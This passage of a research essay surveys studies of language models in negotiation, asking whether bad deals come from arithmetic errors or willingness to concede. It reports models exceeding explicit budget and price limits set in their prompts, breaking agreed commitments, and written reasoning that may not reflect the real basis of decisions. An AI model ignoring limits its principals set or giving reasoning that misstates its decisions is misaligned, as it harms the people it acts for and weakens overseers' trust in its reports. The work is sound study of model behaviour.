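Violations were much more common for some models in *The Automated but Risky Game*, a consumer-market study by Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind *PieArena*. Nine models bargained as buyers and sellers over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. The seller knew a wholesale cost, estimated by GPT-4o, and was told not to sell below it. The buyer had a budget and was told not to exceed it "under any circumstances". Each pair of models bargained over each product at five budgets: 120% of the retail price, the retail price, halfway between retail and wholesale, the wholesale cost, and 80% of the wholesale cost. At the lowest budget, no price satisfies both limits.

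| Model | Bought over budget | Sold below wholesale cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

These averages combine results that varied with the budget. No model overspent when its budget was the retail price or more, so Qwen 2.5 7B's rate at the three lower budgets must have been close to 20%. Among sellers, o4-mini gives the clearest comparison. It never sold below cost at the four budgets where an acceptable price existed, but it sometimes did at the lowest one. Its overall rate of 0.31% is about seven sales, or 1.6% of its negotiations at the lowest budget.

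When no deal is possible, buyers can also fail without conceding. Weak buyers on the lowest budget, especially Qwen 2.5 7B, often stayed within budget but kept asking for a lower price until the 30-round limit instead of walking away, even after the seller had named its final price. Among buyers with large budgets, several models told the seller their budget and then paid more than the retail price, although a cheaper deal was available. They stayed within budget but seem to have treated it as the amount to spend, which is closer to misunderstanding their role than to giving in.

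o3, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 also played in the tournament of Bergemann and colleagues, and as buyers they did not all change in the same way. o3 went over its limit in 2 of 3,000 negotiations there and in about 60 of 2,250 here. GPT-4.1 went from 7 to about 49, while DeepSeek V3 barely changed. The budgets here are tight more often, and the prompt contains no step-by-step check, but neither fact obviously explains why o3 should do worse than GPT-4o mini.

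Some of the difference may come from the scoring. Zhu, Sun and colleagues had the models bargain in ordinary text and used GPT-4o to judge whether the buyer had accepted and what price the seller had last offered. If o3 wrote that it would buy at $18,000 and GPT-4o took this as agreement to the seller's $20,000, the exchange could be recorded as overspending that never happened. They report no check on how often GPT-4o made such mistakes. Misreadings can't account for the whole difference, since it would be strange for them to be so much more common with Qwen 2.5 7B, but a rate of 2 or 3% may be mostly noise.

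In the consumer study, buyers broke their limits more often than sellers for seven of the nine models, whereas sellers did so more often in the tournament's no-deal cases. The seller's role is therefore probably not weaker in general. Only the buyer's message could close a deal in the consumer study, which may explain part of the difference.

### Why the two kinds of game are hard to compare

GPT-4.1 accepted less than its BATNA in 3.2% of its multi-issue deals in *PieArena*, but broke its price limit in only 0.2% of the tournament negotiations where a good price existed. The 3-point difference is due entirely to addition errors only if GPT-4.1's concession margin was the same in both games, which is doubtful for several reasons.

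A price limit is a number in the prompt, in the same units as every offer, whereas the model has to calculate a package's total score. A model that doesn't check can therefore overlook a bad package but will probably still notice a bad price. Bargaining over a single price removes both the addition and the need to decide to do it. The limit is also easier to remember, especially over ten rounds with one opponent rather than 24 turns among six parties.

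The prompts are also worded differently. Bergemann and colleagues' prompt calls the limit a critical rule and requires a check before each decision, whereas the sports-complex prompts describe each party as very open to compromise. A model that tends to concede might do so only under the sports-complex prompts. The type of pressure differs too, because a concession on one of several issues can look like part of a fair trade, while a concession on a single price is plainly a loss.

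If a model still accepts a deal worse than no agreement when bargaining over a single price, that is good evidence that something other than addition went wrong. A low rate of such deals in price games is much weaker evidence about why the same model accepts bad packages in multi-issue games. Experiments that remove the arithmetic within a single multi-issue game avoid most of the differences between the two kinds of game.

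### Do newer models still break price limits?

Capable language models do accept deals worse than no agreement, though apparently seldom. The models in the tournament date from the first half of 2025, and the best of them, o3, broke its limit 3 times in 6,000 negotiations. The newer GPT-5.2 made one bad deal in *PieArena*'s single-price game.

*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including frontier systems, in a way that would show such violations more clearly. The opponent is a program that never breaks its fixed limit, and some games have no price that both sides can accept, so any agreement in those games means the model went past its own limit. Some versions of the program put the model under pressure and others do not, so the effect of pressure doesn't depend on which other model is the opponent, as it did with o3. Zhang and colleagues report that frontier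 models close nearly every possible deal but differ in compliance. However, their compliance measure combines breaches of the limit with offers outside the permitted price range and invalid actions, so a model can do badly on it without ever agreeing to a bad price. The rate of agreement in the games with no acceptable price is a better measure for this question.

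## Experiments that remove the arithmetic or the pressure

Suppose the hospital again offers the scanner company a package worth 52, and the company's model accepts although ending without a deal is worth 57. An experimenter can repeat the situation with one change, having a program print the correct total beside the offer. If the model then stops accepting, it had probably got the total wrong or never worked it out. If it still accepts, a wrong or missing total was not the reason.

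Economists began using this approach on people in the 1990s, to settle a very similar question.

### Kindness or confusion

Andreoni (1995), in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, studied a game in which groups of five people each got 60 tokens a round. Each token a player kept paid them one cent, and each token they gave to the group paid every member half a cent, including the giver. Giving a token raised the group's total earnings but cost the giver half a cent, so players who cared only about their own earnings should have given nothing. Over ten rounds, people gave 44% of their tokens.

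They may have been generous or may not have understood the rules. Andreoni pointed out that a confused player in this game can err only by giving too much, so every mistake looks like kindness. Counts of below-threshold deals are one-sided in the same way.

To separate kindness from confusion, Andreoni paid some players by their rank within the group, from 95 cents for the highest earner down to 65 cents for the lowest. The total prize money was fixed, so giving could only help a player's rivals, and any giving that remained was probably due to confusion. Other players earned the ordinary payoffs but learned their rank after each round.

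| Version of the game | Share of tokens given | Decisions to give nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.07% | 27.75% |
| Ordinary pay, players see their rank | 22.79% | 43.25% |
| Pay depends on rank | 12.55% | 74.50% |

On average across the rounds, Andreoni attributed 33% of the decisions to give to confusion and 43% to kindness. The other 23% could be either. That share corresponds to the drop in giving between the ordinary game and a version that showed players their rank but paid them the same way. Seeing their rank may have cleared up some players' confusion, or it may have focused them on finishing first. Without this version, Andreoni would have had to attribute that drop to kindness too.

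Houser and Kurzban (2002), in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, instead had each of 32 subjects play with three computers, and told them so. Before every decision, subjects saw how many tokens the computers would give that round, which their own choices could not change. They still gave 28.6% of their tokens, compared with 52.8% for 20 subjects in all-human groups. Houser and Kurzban attributed 54% of ordinary giving to confusion, the ratio of the two rates. This is within the 33% to 57% range implied by Andreoni's figures.

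Paying by rank probably overstates confusion, because it complicates the instructions and counts any remaining selflessness as confusion. Playing against computers with announced gifts probably understates it, because the incentives are plainer than they are among people. Since the two designs probably err in opposite directions, their agreement is stronger evidence, though both samples were small. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* cites two later studies, from 2010 and 2016, in which people also played against computers and nobody else gained.

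### Asking for the score first

The smallest change an experimenter can make is to have the prompt tell the model to state what an offer is worth to it and what it gets without a deal before accepting or rejecting, while a program logs both numbers. Suppose the model accepts an offer worth 52 when no deal is worth 57. If it stated 62 for the offer, that suggests a miscalculation. If it stated 0 for no deal, that suggests a misunderstanding. If it stated both values correctly, that suggests it conceded or failed to act on the comparison.

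With enough offers, these logs give the split between knowing and mistaken acceptances described earlier.

But asking a model to write a total may change its behaviour. The model may do a sum that it would otherwise have skipped and pay more attention to its points, so the log could describe a more careful negotiator than the one the experimenter wanted to study. In García and colleagues' ablation, GPT-4o mini proposed about four times as many wrong deals when the prompt didn't tell it to add up its scores, which suggests that the effect can be large.

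The usual response is to use separate groups, as Andreoni did with rank information, and run half of the negotiations without the request. If the model accepts 22% of below-threshold offers in both halves, the logged scores are a fair guide to both. If it accepts 22% without the request and 12% with it, the logs can explain only the 12%. The cause of the 10-point difference is unclear, as with Andreoni's 23%, because the request could have corrected the model's sums or strengthened its motive to protect its score.

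With a language model, unlike with a person, the experimenter can also stop a conversation at the offer, copy it many times, and ask some copies only for a decision and others only for a score. The request for a score then can't influence the decision. If the scoring copies overvalue the offer 15% of the time and the deciding copies accept it 22% of the time, miscalculation can account for at most 15 of those 22 percentage points, and at least 7 must have another cause. This assumes that both kinds of copy make the same mistakes. They may not, because a copy asked for a score will probably calculate it, while a copy asked only to accept or reject the offer may go by a rough impression.

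### Printing the correct total

A stronger intervention does the arithmetic for the model. A program reads the terms on offer, looks up their points and prints a line such as "This package is worth 52 points to you." As with a single price, σ shrinks almost to zero, so an unbiased miscalculator should stop accepting offers worse than no agreement, while a model that knowingly concedes should keep accepting them.

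Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, has run an experiment close to this one. Copies of Qwen3-Next-80B, an open model from Alibaba, represented three groups. One representative, the proposer, chose a plan from a menu of four, and all three then voted. If anyone voted no, each group got its fallback. In one game the payoffs were:

| Plan | Proposer's group | Requesting group | Third group | Groups that gain |
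|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested plan | 51 | 58 | 60 | 3 |
| Plan actually offered | 77 | 33 | 71 | 2 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 | 0 |
| Other compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 | 3 |

Before the proposer chose, the representative who stood to lose from the 77-point plan publicly asked for a plan that would benefit everyone. In this game the proposer ignored the request and offered the plan that gave its own group the most points. The representative who had made the request voted no, and the proposer's group ended up with 41 points instead of the 51 or 57 it could have had.

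In each of 60 games, Ali gave two copies of the proposer the same payoffs, request and reminder that the offer needed three yes votes. One copy also saw the last column of the table, which showed how many groups would gain from each plan. The copies with that column reached an agreement that helped everyone in 31 games, compared with 6 for the copies without it. In 26 games only the copy with the column succeeded, and in one game only the copy without it.

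The counts corrected proposers that asked for too much, which is a different fault from accepting too little. Even with the counts, proposers did no better than chance. Two of the four plans helped everyone, so a random choice would have offered one of them half the time.

The result also makes the effect of a printed total harder to interpret. The proposers could already see every payoff, and in a screening test the model had picked the plan that paid it most in 11 of 12 cases, so it hardly needed help comparing 33 with 42. The count probably worked by drawing attention to how the others would vote, or by giving the proposer a simple rule, such as choosing any plan marked 3. Ali notes that the experiment can't distinguish these explanations. Similarly, if printing "52" beside an offer stops a model from accepting it, the model may have had the wrong total before, or it may have had no total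 and ignored the offer's value until the number appeared.

Ali's matched reminder limits this problem. In an earlier set of 60 games, only the proposers that saw the counts got the repeated reminder about three votes, and agreements rose from 1 to 37. The later games gave the reminder to both copies, so only the numbers differed. A negotiation experiment could do the same by printing "No agreement is worth 57 points to you" in every condition and varying only whether the offer's own score appears.

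The votes are more direct evidence about bad deals. Every voter saw how many points its group would get from the offer and from the fallback. In the 60 games with the matched reminder, proposers made 83 offers that would have lost the requesting group points, and its representative rejected all of them. It also rejected all 82 such offers in the earlier games. Zero acceptances in 165 votes is compatible with a true acceptance rate of up to about 2%, but it is far below the rates that Sarker and colleagues found when models without reasoning had to score packages themselves.

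There are reasons to expect such a clean record, though. Ali admitted a model to the experiment only if it rejected all six losing offers in the screening test, so models that tend to give in would have been excluded. The voters also faced little pressure, because they had one final offer and no long conversation in which a counterpart could plead or insist. Most importantly, every voter saw the printed comparison, so the votes don't show whether it affected their decisions.

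GPT-4.1, which did worst at stating its own payoff in *PieArena*, provides slightly stronger evidence. In another of Ali's studies, it voted with its own payoffs printed beside the fallback. Under majority rule, 15 harmful plans passed, each with a vote against it, presumably from the group that lost. If GPT-4.1 were knowingly giving in, that group should have voted yes at least sometimes. But a model that gave in only 3% of the time would usually not do so in any of 15 votes, so this evidence is still weak.

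### Letting code do part of the work

Between no help and a printed total there are intermediate steps, and comparing them can show which part of the calculation goes wrong.

| Help the model gets | What can still cause a bad deal |
|---|---|
| None | any error, or concession |
| A calculator | misread rows, outdated terms, a failed comparison, concession |
| The correct total | a failed comparison, a wrong idea of what no deal pays, concession |
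| The correct total and the words "5 points worse than no deal" | concession, or ignoring the message |

Suppose a model accepts 22% of bad offers with no help, 18% with a calculator, 7% when given the offer's total value, and 5% when also given the full comparison with no agreement. Errors in adding then account for about 4 percentage points, errors in reading the table and tracking the terms for 11, and errors in comparing for 2. The remaining 5% are the most likely to reflect a willingness to concede. These shares depend on the order in which the help is added, because a model that both misreads a row and adds wrongly will not improve until it gets help with both.

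Code can also decide whether to accept an offer. One of the rule-based negotiators in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026), a tournament between different kinds of bargaining program, compares each offer with a threshold that falls slowly at first and faster as its turns run out. On its last turn it accepts any offer that meets a fixed minimum. With a minimum of 57, such a program might insist on 80 early in the talks, but it would never take 52. If a rule like this prevents every bad deal, the results still don't show why the model would have accepted one. To learn that, the experimenter should record the model's own decision before the rule can overrule it.

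Early systems went further and let the program choose the price. Xia, He and colleagues (2024) found in *Measuring Bargaining Abilities of LLMs* that language models did much worse as buyers than as sellers, and that bigger models didn't do much better. When a program set the buyer's offers and the model only turned them into sentences, the share of negotiations that ended in a deal rose from 26.67% to 88.88%, and profits rose about tenfold. *FishBargain* (2025), a sales assistant for the Chinese second-hand marketplace Xianyu, similarly calculates counter-offers with a formula that uses the buyer's latest offer and the seller's bottom price, and a model writes the message.

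Xia and colleagues' results are useful history, but they can't separate calculation errors from willingness to concede. Their program did the arithmetic and also chose how far to concede, so either change could explain the improvement. In addition, the buyers' main problem was that they made too few deals.

Experiments can also take away a model's room to calculate. In *The Price of Thought*, Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues (2025) had models play three cooperative and bargaining games against copies of themselves, with reasoning mode on or off. In one, Deal or No Deal, two players divide a pool of items, each with different private values for them, then secretly submit the share they want. If the two claims conflict, both players get nothing. In another, Air Balloon Survival, two players agree on which items to keep within a weight limit, which takes much more calculation. Scores run from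 0 to 100.

| Model | Deal or No Deal: on | Deal or No Deal: off | Air Balloon: on | Air Balloon: off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.9 | 32.3 | 98.0 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 75.7 | 23.7 | 97.5 | 82.2 |
| Claude 4 | 94.4 | 90.1 | 83.8 | 26.2 |
| Qwen-3 80B | 57.9 | 22.5 | 88.7 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.3 | 43.5 | 2.3 | 40.9 |

Most models did far better with reasoning. Claude 4 hardly needed it for the simpler division of items but did very badly without it in the balloon game, as one would expect if reasoning mainly helps with hard arithmetic. GPT-5 showed the opposite pattern, with its performance dropping much more in the simpler game when reasoning was off. The Llama row compares two different models, since the "on" version is one DeepSeek retrained on the output of its own reasoning model.

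The scores also multiply the quality of the outcome by the share of games that a model finished within the rules. In Deal or No Deal, the program ends a game after a single formatting mistake, so GPT-5's fall to 32.3 could come from bad deals, conflicting claims or broken formatting. Since conflicting claims score 0, no deal can be worse than failing to agree. The results show that reasoning improves bargaining in general, but not whether it prevents deals that are worse than no agreement.

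### Making the sum longer

Experimenters can also test the arithmetic by varying the number of issues so that the sum gets longer but the offer's total value stays the same, then checking whether bad deals increase. Adding real issues would also create new trades between the parties, and having more concessions to cite may make it easier for a model to justify a loss.

Adding rows that can't affect the outcome is a cleaner test. The company's table could include five extra issues, such as the language of the invoice, with every option worth 6 points. The walk-away point would rise by 30 points to match. The hospital's offer would then be worth 82 points and no deal 87, so the gap would still be 5. The model would have to add ten numbers instead of five, but picking the wrong option in a new row wouldn't change the total. Any increase in bad deals would therefore come from the extra addition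 or the longer prompt.

The experimenter can test reading instead by giving the new rows different points for different options. If the model misreads each row 2% of the time, the chance of at least one misread is 9.6% with five rows and 18.3% with ten. Only some of those misreads would raise the total enough to matter, so bad deals would increase by less than misreads do.

If models are disposed to concede, removing either the arithmetic or the pressure should change nothing. Hakimov and colleagues varied the length of the balloon game problem, using 15 or 35 items, but they scored agreements against the best possible selection, not a walk-away point.

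### Replaying one history

Two negotiations with the same model soon diverge because each message depends on the earlier ones. To avoid this, the experimenter can run a replay, which means saving a conversation up to the offer, changing one element, and having the model continue from there. The changed element could be the printed total, the last sentence of the hospital's message, or one term of the package. Each version gives a single answer if the model's randomness is switched off. Otherwise, the experimenter can run each version a hundred times to estimate how likely the model is to accept.

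*MASTraceBench* already contains software for this. Its negotiation task records the proposals that groups of cooperating models consider before sending one. To grade an unsent proposal, the program substitutes it for the one sent in the original conversation and checks whether the opponent accepts, with randomness off. The task can't produce a deal worse than no agreement, because each side scores 0 if talks break down and no deal scores lower. Giving each side a positive score for no agreement would make such deals possible.

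Ali also replayed 36 stored GPT-4.1 negotiations, eliciting four new final offers from each, with and without each of two changes to what the proposer saw. One change added extra payoff labels. The other was an aid that counted the groups that would gain, repeated the number of votes required, and told the proposer to assume that groups vote for gains and against losses. The aid made proposers 31.9 percentage points more likely to choose the best plan that could pass. In the 12 histories with conflicting interests and a unanimity rule, proposers offered the compromise once under the standard instructions and nine times with the aid. A test of bad deals would also cross two factors, but this experiment measured only proposals, because nobody voted on the offers.

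A replay tests one decision in a situation the model might not have reached itself. If the saved conversation shows the company's model agreeing to one term after another, it may accept the last bad term to stay consistent. It might never have conceded so much if it had seen printed totals from the start. Full games with printed totals are noisier than replays but provide a useful check on them.

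### A counterpart that doesn't vary

The experimenter can also fix the counterpart's behaviour and leave the conversation free. Zhang and colleagues played each model against the same scripted bargainer in 1,800 price negotiations, with the same limits and random draws. A program made the bargainer's decisions, and GPT-5.2 only put them into words.

In 600 of the negotiations, no price suited both sides. Twelve of the 13 models never reached an agreement in these, and Qwen3.6-Plus did so in one game (0.17%). The models, which included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, ran at their highest available reasoning effort. Some models broke rules, and GLM-5.1 sometimes made offers past its own limit in these games, but none of those offers led to a deal.

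The script also let Zhang and colleagues change the words without changing the prices. In some versions the messages revealed whether the counterpart was conciliatory or aggressive, and in matching versions they were neutral. All 13 models captured less of the available gain when the messages revealed the counterpart's attitude. The loss ranged from 0.9% of the distance between the two limits for GPT-5.4 to 6.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to models conceding too much in response to warm messages and playing erratically in response to pressuring ones.

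So friendly or threatening words can move a model's price within its limits, but in these games they almost never moved it past them. The same may not be true of multi-issue deals, where a model has to work out its limits.

Zhang and colleagues also tried giving the model correct information, either the best possible estimate of the counterpart's hidden limit, urgency and stance, or the true values. The estimate closed only 1% of Claude Opus 4.7's gap to an ideal player and made GPT-4o mini slightly worse. Even with the true values, GPT-4o mini kept 98% of its gap, so it seems unable to act on good information. Its problem was not conceding too readily, since it reached only 52% of the possible deals. A model that still accepts bad deals after being shown the totals might therefore be conceding, or might simply not be using the number.

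### Offering the same terms with nobody on the other side

A last design removes the reason to be accommodating. The model sees the same payoff table and package, but no hospital gains if it accepts. In the simplest form, the model chooses between the package and a payment of 57 points. If it still takes the package, kindness and social pressure can't explain the choice, and the likely cause is some error.

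The plain choice removes both the other party and the idea of reaching an agreement. A model might treat a signed deal as success even if it isn't trying to please the hospital. To separate these effects, the experimenter can have the model negotiate after telling it that its counterpart is a program with fixed replies that gains nothing from a deal. Any difference between this version and the plain choice would then come from the model treating agreement as a goal.

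Houser and Kurzban's caution about their computer players applies here too. A plain choice has a shorter prompt, fewer outdated offers to confuse the model and less text between the table and the decision. The model will probably make fewer errors, and the experimenter would wrongly attribute part of that improvement to the absence of social motives. The version with a program keeps the conversation equally long, but the model may respond to pleading in the same way whoever it thinks wrote it.

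Houser and Kurzban also worried that some subjects gave tokens to save the experimenters money. Similarly, a language model might accept because it guesses that the prompt's writer wants a deal. Removing the hospital doesn't rule this out, so some acceptances that look like errors might still be attempts to please.

### The four-cell test

Each of these designs removes either the arithmetic or the pressure. Because pressure can cause both concessions and errors, it is more informative to vary the two independently in one experiment. The experimenter makes four versions of a saved conversation that ends with the hospital's offer. In two versions, the program prints the offer's correct score. In one version with the score and one without it, the hospital adds a plea, for instance that its team has worked for weeks and will be bitterly disappointed. The company's fallback of 57 appears in all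 four.

The acceptance formula gives the predictions. Suppose that σ is 5 when the model scores an offer itself and 1 when it sees the total, which allows for a few lapses. For an offer 5 points short, four kinds of model would accept at these rates:

| Model | No total, no plea | No total, plea | Total, no plea | Total, plea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalculates, ignores pleas | 16% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
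| Always scores accurately (σ = 1), gives up to 6 points after a plea | 0% | 84% | 0% | 84% |
| Miscalculates, and a plea doubles its errors | 16% | 31% | 0% | 0% |
| Miscalculates, and gives up to 3 points after a plea | 16% | 34% | 0% | 2% |

The first two rows are easy to tell apart. The last two are almost identical, although one model is only distracted and the other knowingly concedes. The printed total hides the concession because a model willing to give up 3 points still rejects an offer 5 points short once the score is clear. From these rates, an experimenter might conclude that the plea only interferes with the arithmetic.

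Offers closer to the walk-away point solve this. When an offer is 2 points short, with the total printed and the plea added, the distracted model accepts 2% of the time and the conceding model 84%. The test therefore needs offers that fall short by several different amounts. It also needs some offers above 57, to detect a model that starts rejecting everything when shown a score.

The plea must not change what the model gets without a deal. In one of Shah and colleagues' prompts, the house seller wants to "liquidate your property come what may", but a few lines later will not accept less than $225,000. If the seller took $220,000, it would follow the first sentence and violate the second, and a reader couldn't tell from the record which sentence described its real alternative to a deal. Putting the pressure only in the counterpart's message, as in Liu's scripted tactics, is safer.

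No published study appears to test deals worse than no agreement under all four conditions, with and without a total supplied and with and without pressure to concede. Ali's voters always saw the printed comparison and never faced much pressure, so they cover one condition. Zhang and colleagues' price games come closest to covering the two conditions with a total, because a single price needs no adding and the counterpart's tone varied. Models in those games accepted such deals at a rate of practically zero, with or without pressure. Neither study tests the other two conditions, in which a model has to score a multi-issue package itself, with and without a plea.

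The experiment would need only about 90 replays per cell for each size of shortfall to have an 80% chance of distinguishing an acceptance rate of 16% from one of 34%. The replays should come from many different conversations, because 90 answers to one saved history would show little beyond how the model treats that history.

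## What the model's own reasoning shows

Many negotiating models write private text before they commit to anything, and researchers can search that text for the cause of a particular bad deal without running a new experiment. The text may be a scratchpad that the prompt asks for, or a reasoning trace that some models produce on their own before they answer. Scratchpad prompts like the ones Carrasco Pollo and colleagues used in the scorable games tell the model to calculate its scores for past deals, so a stored transcript may already contain a score that researchers can check.

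### Sorting bad deals by what the model wrote

The researcher starts with the accepted deals that a program has found to be below the walk-away point. For each one, the researcher looks in the private text for the score the model gave the deal, then compares it with the true score and with the decision. Suppose the scanner company's model again accepts the hospital's offer, which is worth 52 when no deal is worth 57. These three private notes are invented:

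| Type | Private note (invented) | Score in the note |
|---|---|---|
| Misscored | "Price 14, delivery 17, warranty 11, training 10, payment 8. Total 60, three above my minimum. Accept." | 60 |
| Scored correctly and accepted | "14 + 9 + 11 + 10 + 8 = 52, and walking away pays 57. But they have moved a long way and I don't want to lose them. Accept." | 52 |
| Never scored | "They have met us halfway on all five issues. A balanced deal is good for both of us. Accept." | none |

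The misscored note suggests a calculation error, since the model used the 17 points for delivery in 12 weeks when the hospital wants it in 8. The correctly scored note suggests a willingness to concede. In the note without a score, the model may have gone by a rough impression, which counts as a calculation error, or it may have worked out the score of 52 without writing it down and conceded anyway.

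Because some deals are unscored, the sorting gives a range for the share of bad deals due to concession. Suppose a model makes 40 bad deals, of which 18 are misscored, 10 are scored correctly and 12 have no score. Concession accounts for 10 of the 40 (25%) if every unscored deal was a miscalculation, and for 22 (55%) if every one was a concession.

A researcher can easily misclassify a deal. A model may add correctly but score an old version of the offer, so the program has to recompute the total both for the options the model lists and for those actually on the table. A note can also contain several totals. In one, GPT-4 valued a package at 49 and then, counting on a bonus, at 59. The last total before the decision is the sensible one to use. If the note correctly totals the deal at 52 but assumes that reaching no agreement is worth 0, the model misunderstood its alternative and did not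 knowingly concede.

### What real transcripts contain

No published study appears to have sorted deals worse than no agreement in this way. Several studies have, however, logged models' private text in games where no such deal was possible, and tested whether that text matched behaviour. In *Evaluating Language Model Agency Through Negotiations*, Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) had models from 2023 negotiate rental agreements as landlord and tenant. Before each public message, a model wrote a "mental note" of up to 64 words listing the terms it would accept on each issue. The researchers then checked whether its next offer gave away more than the note allowed. On a scale where 1 means that no offer did, models playing against themselves scored between 0.79 (Google's chat-bison and Anthropic's claude-2) and 0.91 (GPT-4 and GPT-3.5).

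A model that had just written down a limit sometimes went past it. It may have been willing to concede, or it may have failed to take the limit into account, and the scores don't show which.

The notes also determined what counted as an agreement. If the landlord noted a rent of $1,000, the tenant noted $900, and both announced that they agreed on all issues, the program recorded no agreement. Davidson and colleagues don't report how often this happened. The figure would be useful, because in each such case at least one side was wrong about the terms. The opposite mismatch was common. When claude-2 played itself, the two notes matched in 61% of games, but both sides also used the required phrase in only 26% of games.

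One note in the appendix to Davidson and colleagues' paper shows how a model can accept an offer for a bad reason without doing any arithmetic. Command-light, a small model from the company Cohere, wrote that the landlord should accept the tenant's offer because a counteroffer "would result in a total payoff of 0". That is false, since only a failure to agree gives a payoff of 0. The note doesn't score the offer, and the offer may not have had a score. The note lists a rent of $1,425 and a lease of 32 months, while the payoff tables in the appendix run in steps of $100 and three months. Classifying notes only by whether they state a score would put this one under "never scored" and miss the misunderstanding. Davidson and colleagues call the transcript suspect and warn that stored responses in the vendor's software may have affected it.

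### Losing track of what was agreed

Newer models also lose track of terms. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) had pairs of models share a pool of resources, such as wood and stone, that each needed for private projects. The models sent up to five messages each and then submitted their purchases at the same time. If they asked for more than the pool held, both got nothing. Yao and colleagues used only scenarios that every model could solve alone with full information, so difficulty with the sums can't explain much of what went wrong.

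The models' requests were too high in 15.7% of rounds across 720 four-round games. According to another language model's review of the transcripts, a player had broken a public commitment without warning in 41.7% of those failed rounds, compared with 17.1% of all rounds.

In one printed example, a player proposed to take 2 stone and 8 wood and leave its partner 8 stone and 2 wood. The partner accepted and bought its agreed share. The proposer then recalculated its purchase, found that 10 wood would let it run its best project twice, and bought 10 instead of the agreed 8. Their purchases totaled 12 wood from a supply of 10, and both scored 0.

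Yao and colleagues call this "proposer amnesia" and state that the private text contains no reference to the agreement. I'm not sure the label fits, because the model wrote that it assumed the partner had taken "around 5-8 stone as discussed", so it remembered part of the conversation. It also wrote that two runs would be excellent if the supply allowed it. It may have forgotten the promise about wood, or it may have gambled. A reader can't be certain from the private text whether the cause was a wrong belief or a choice.

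Yao and colleagues got better evidence by changing the prompt. For one pair of models, Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, they put both players' project details in both prompts. The share of rounds in which the players had incompatible ideas of the situation fell from 37.5% to 1.0%, but the share with a broken commitment hardly changed (14.8% to 13.8%). The added details corrected the players' mistaken beliefs about each other's projects, so the broken commitments must have had another cause. The players could still have failed to look back at the agreement, which the added details did nothing to prevent.

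These labels depend on how accurately a language model interprets transcripts. Yao and colleagues compared their model's labels with human labels on 40 rounds. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.63 for broken commitments but only 0.30 for whether players had repaired a misunderstanding. A program can check whether a model wrote 52 or 60 far more reliably than anyone can judge why it gave in, which is a good reason to start the sorting with the numbers.

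### Correct beliefs, poor bargains

A model can also have an accurate belief and fail to use it. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, two copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B bargained over a car, with ten terms such as price, delivery and warranty. In some games, one or both sides received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. A language model extracted each side's beliefs about its partner from the reasoning traces. By the middle of the negotiation, informed models were right about more than 70% of the preferences they had mentioned.

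Telling only the seller the buyer's preferences raised the buyer's average result by 0.069 and lowered the seller's by 0.044, on a scale from 0 (the walk-away point) to 1 (the ideal deal). In a repeat with DeepSeek-R1, the buyer gained almost the same amount (0.070) and the seller lost less (0.016). Sellers tended to move their offers towards what they believed the buyer wanted, but got little in return on their own priorities.

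This looks more like a tendency to accommodate than a mistake about the partner, but it doesn't show that the sellers knew what they were giving up. The printed prompts label a model's own preferences critical, important or flexible but assign no points, so the seller had no exact score to calculate. The walk-away point was also the value of the worst possible contract, and the rules required every deal to be worth more than that, so all the concessions were within the sellers' limits.

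*Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (2026) separates mistaken beliefs from poor use of them. A language model is trained to write out its belief about the other side's priorities, with probabilities, on every turn. A program computes which move would be best if that belief were true. The researchers compare the belief with the other side's actual priorities, and the model's move with the program's recommendation. On 1,054 turns from human negotiations held out from training, the model's top guess was right 51.8% of the time, while its average confidence was 72.5%.

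The same two checks would work for a deal's score and the decision to accept it.

### Whether the written score drives the decision

All of this assumes that the model's written reasoning is connected to its choices. Davidson and colleagues define faithfulness as how accurately a model's written reasoning explains its answer. Their own measure tests only whether the model's note is consistent with its next offer. The two could match because the note guided the offer, or because the model leaned towards certain terms from the start and wrote both accordingly.

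The sorting is vulnerable to the problem mentioned earlier, that a model may decide to accept first and then write a total that fits. This would make concessions look like miscalculations but would rarely do the reverse, because a correct total of 52 is a reason to reject the deal.

A correct total in the model's reasoning can be much stronger evidence of concession than an inflated total is of miscalculation, as some invented rates show. Suppose that a model that miscalculates its way into a bad deal writes an inflated total, one above its walk-away point, 98% of the time. The other 2% of the time, it writes the correct total but acts on something else. Suppose that a model that knowingly concedes writes the correct total 70% of the time and an inflated one 30% of the time. A correct total is then 35 times as likely under concession as under miscalculation (0.70 / 0.02), while an inflated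 total is only about three times as likely under miscalculation as under concession (0.98 / 0.30). If the two causes are equally common to begin with, a correct total makes concession 97% likely, and an inflated total makes miscalculation 77% likely.

If a model scores a deal correctly and then accepts it, that is strong evidence against miscalculation, provided it wrote the score before deciding. It doesn't quite prove willingness to concede, because the model may still have failed to compare the score with the 57 it would get from no agreement. A wrong score is weaker evidence for miscalculation, because the model may have fitted the score to its decision, or may have miscalculated but been ready to accept a deal worth 52 anyway.

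An experimenter can test whether the written total matters by editing it. In the misscored note from the table, the experimenter would change the 17 for delivery to 9 and the total from 60 to 52, delete the model's conclusion, and let the model continue. If it now rejects the offer, the written score probably determined the decision. If it still accepts, either it was willing to take a deal scored below 57 in its notes, or the written score had little effect on its decision. The experimenter should also make the reverse edit, raising a correct 52 to 60 in the notes of models that rejected the offer. In both edits, the row and the total have to change together, because a model may notice that its numbers don't add up.

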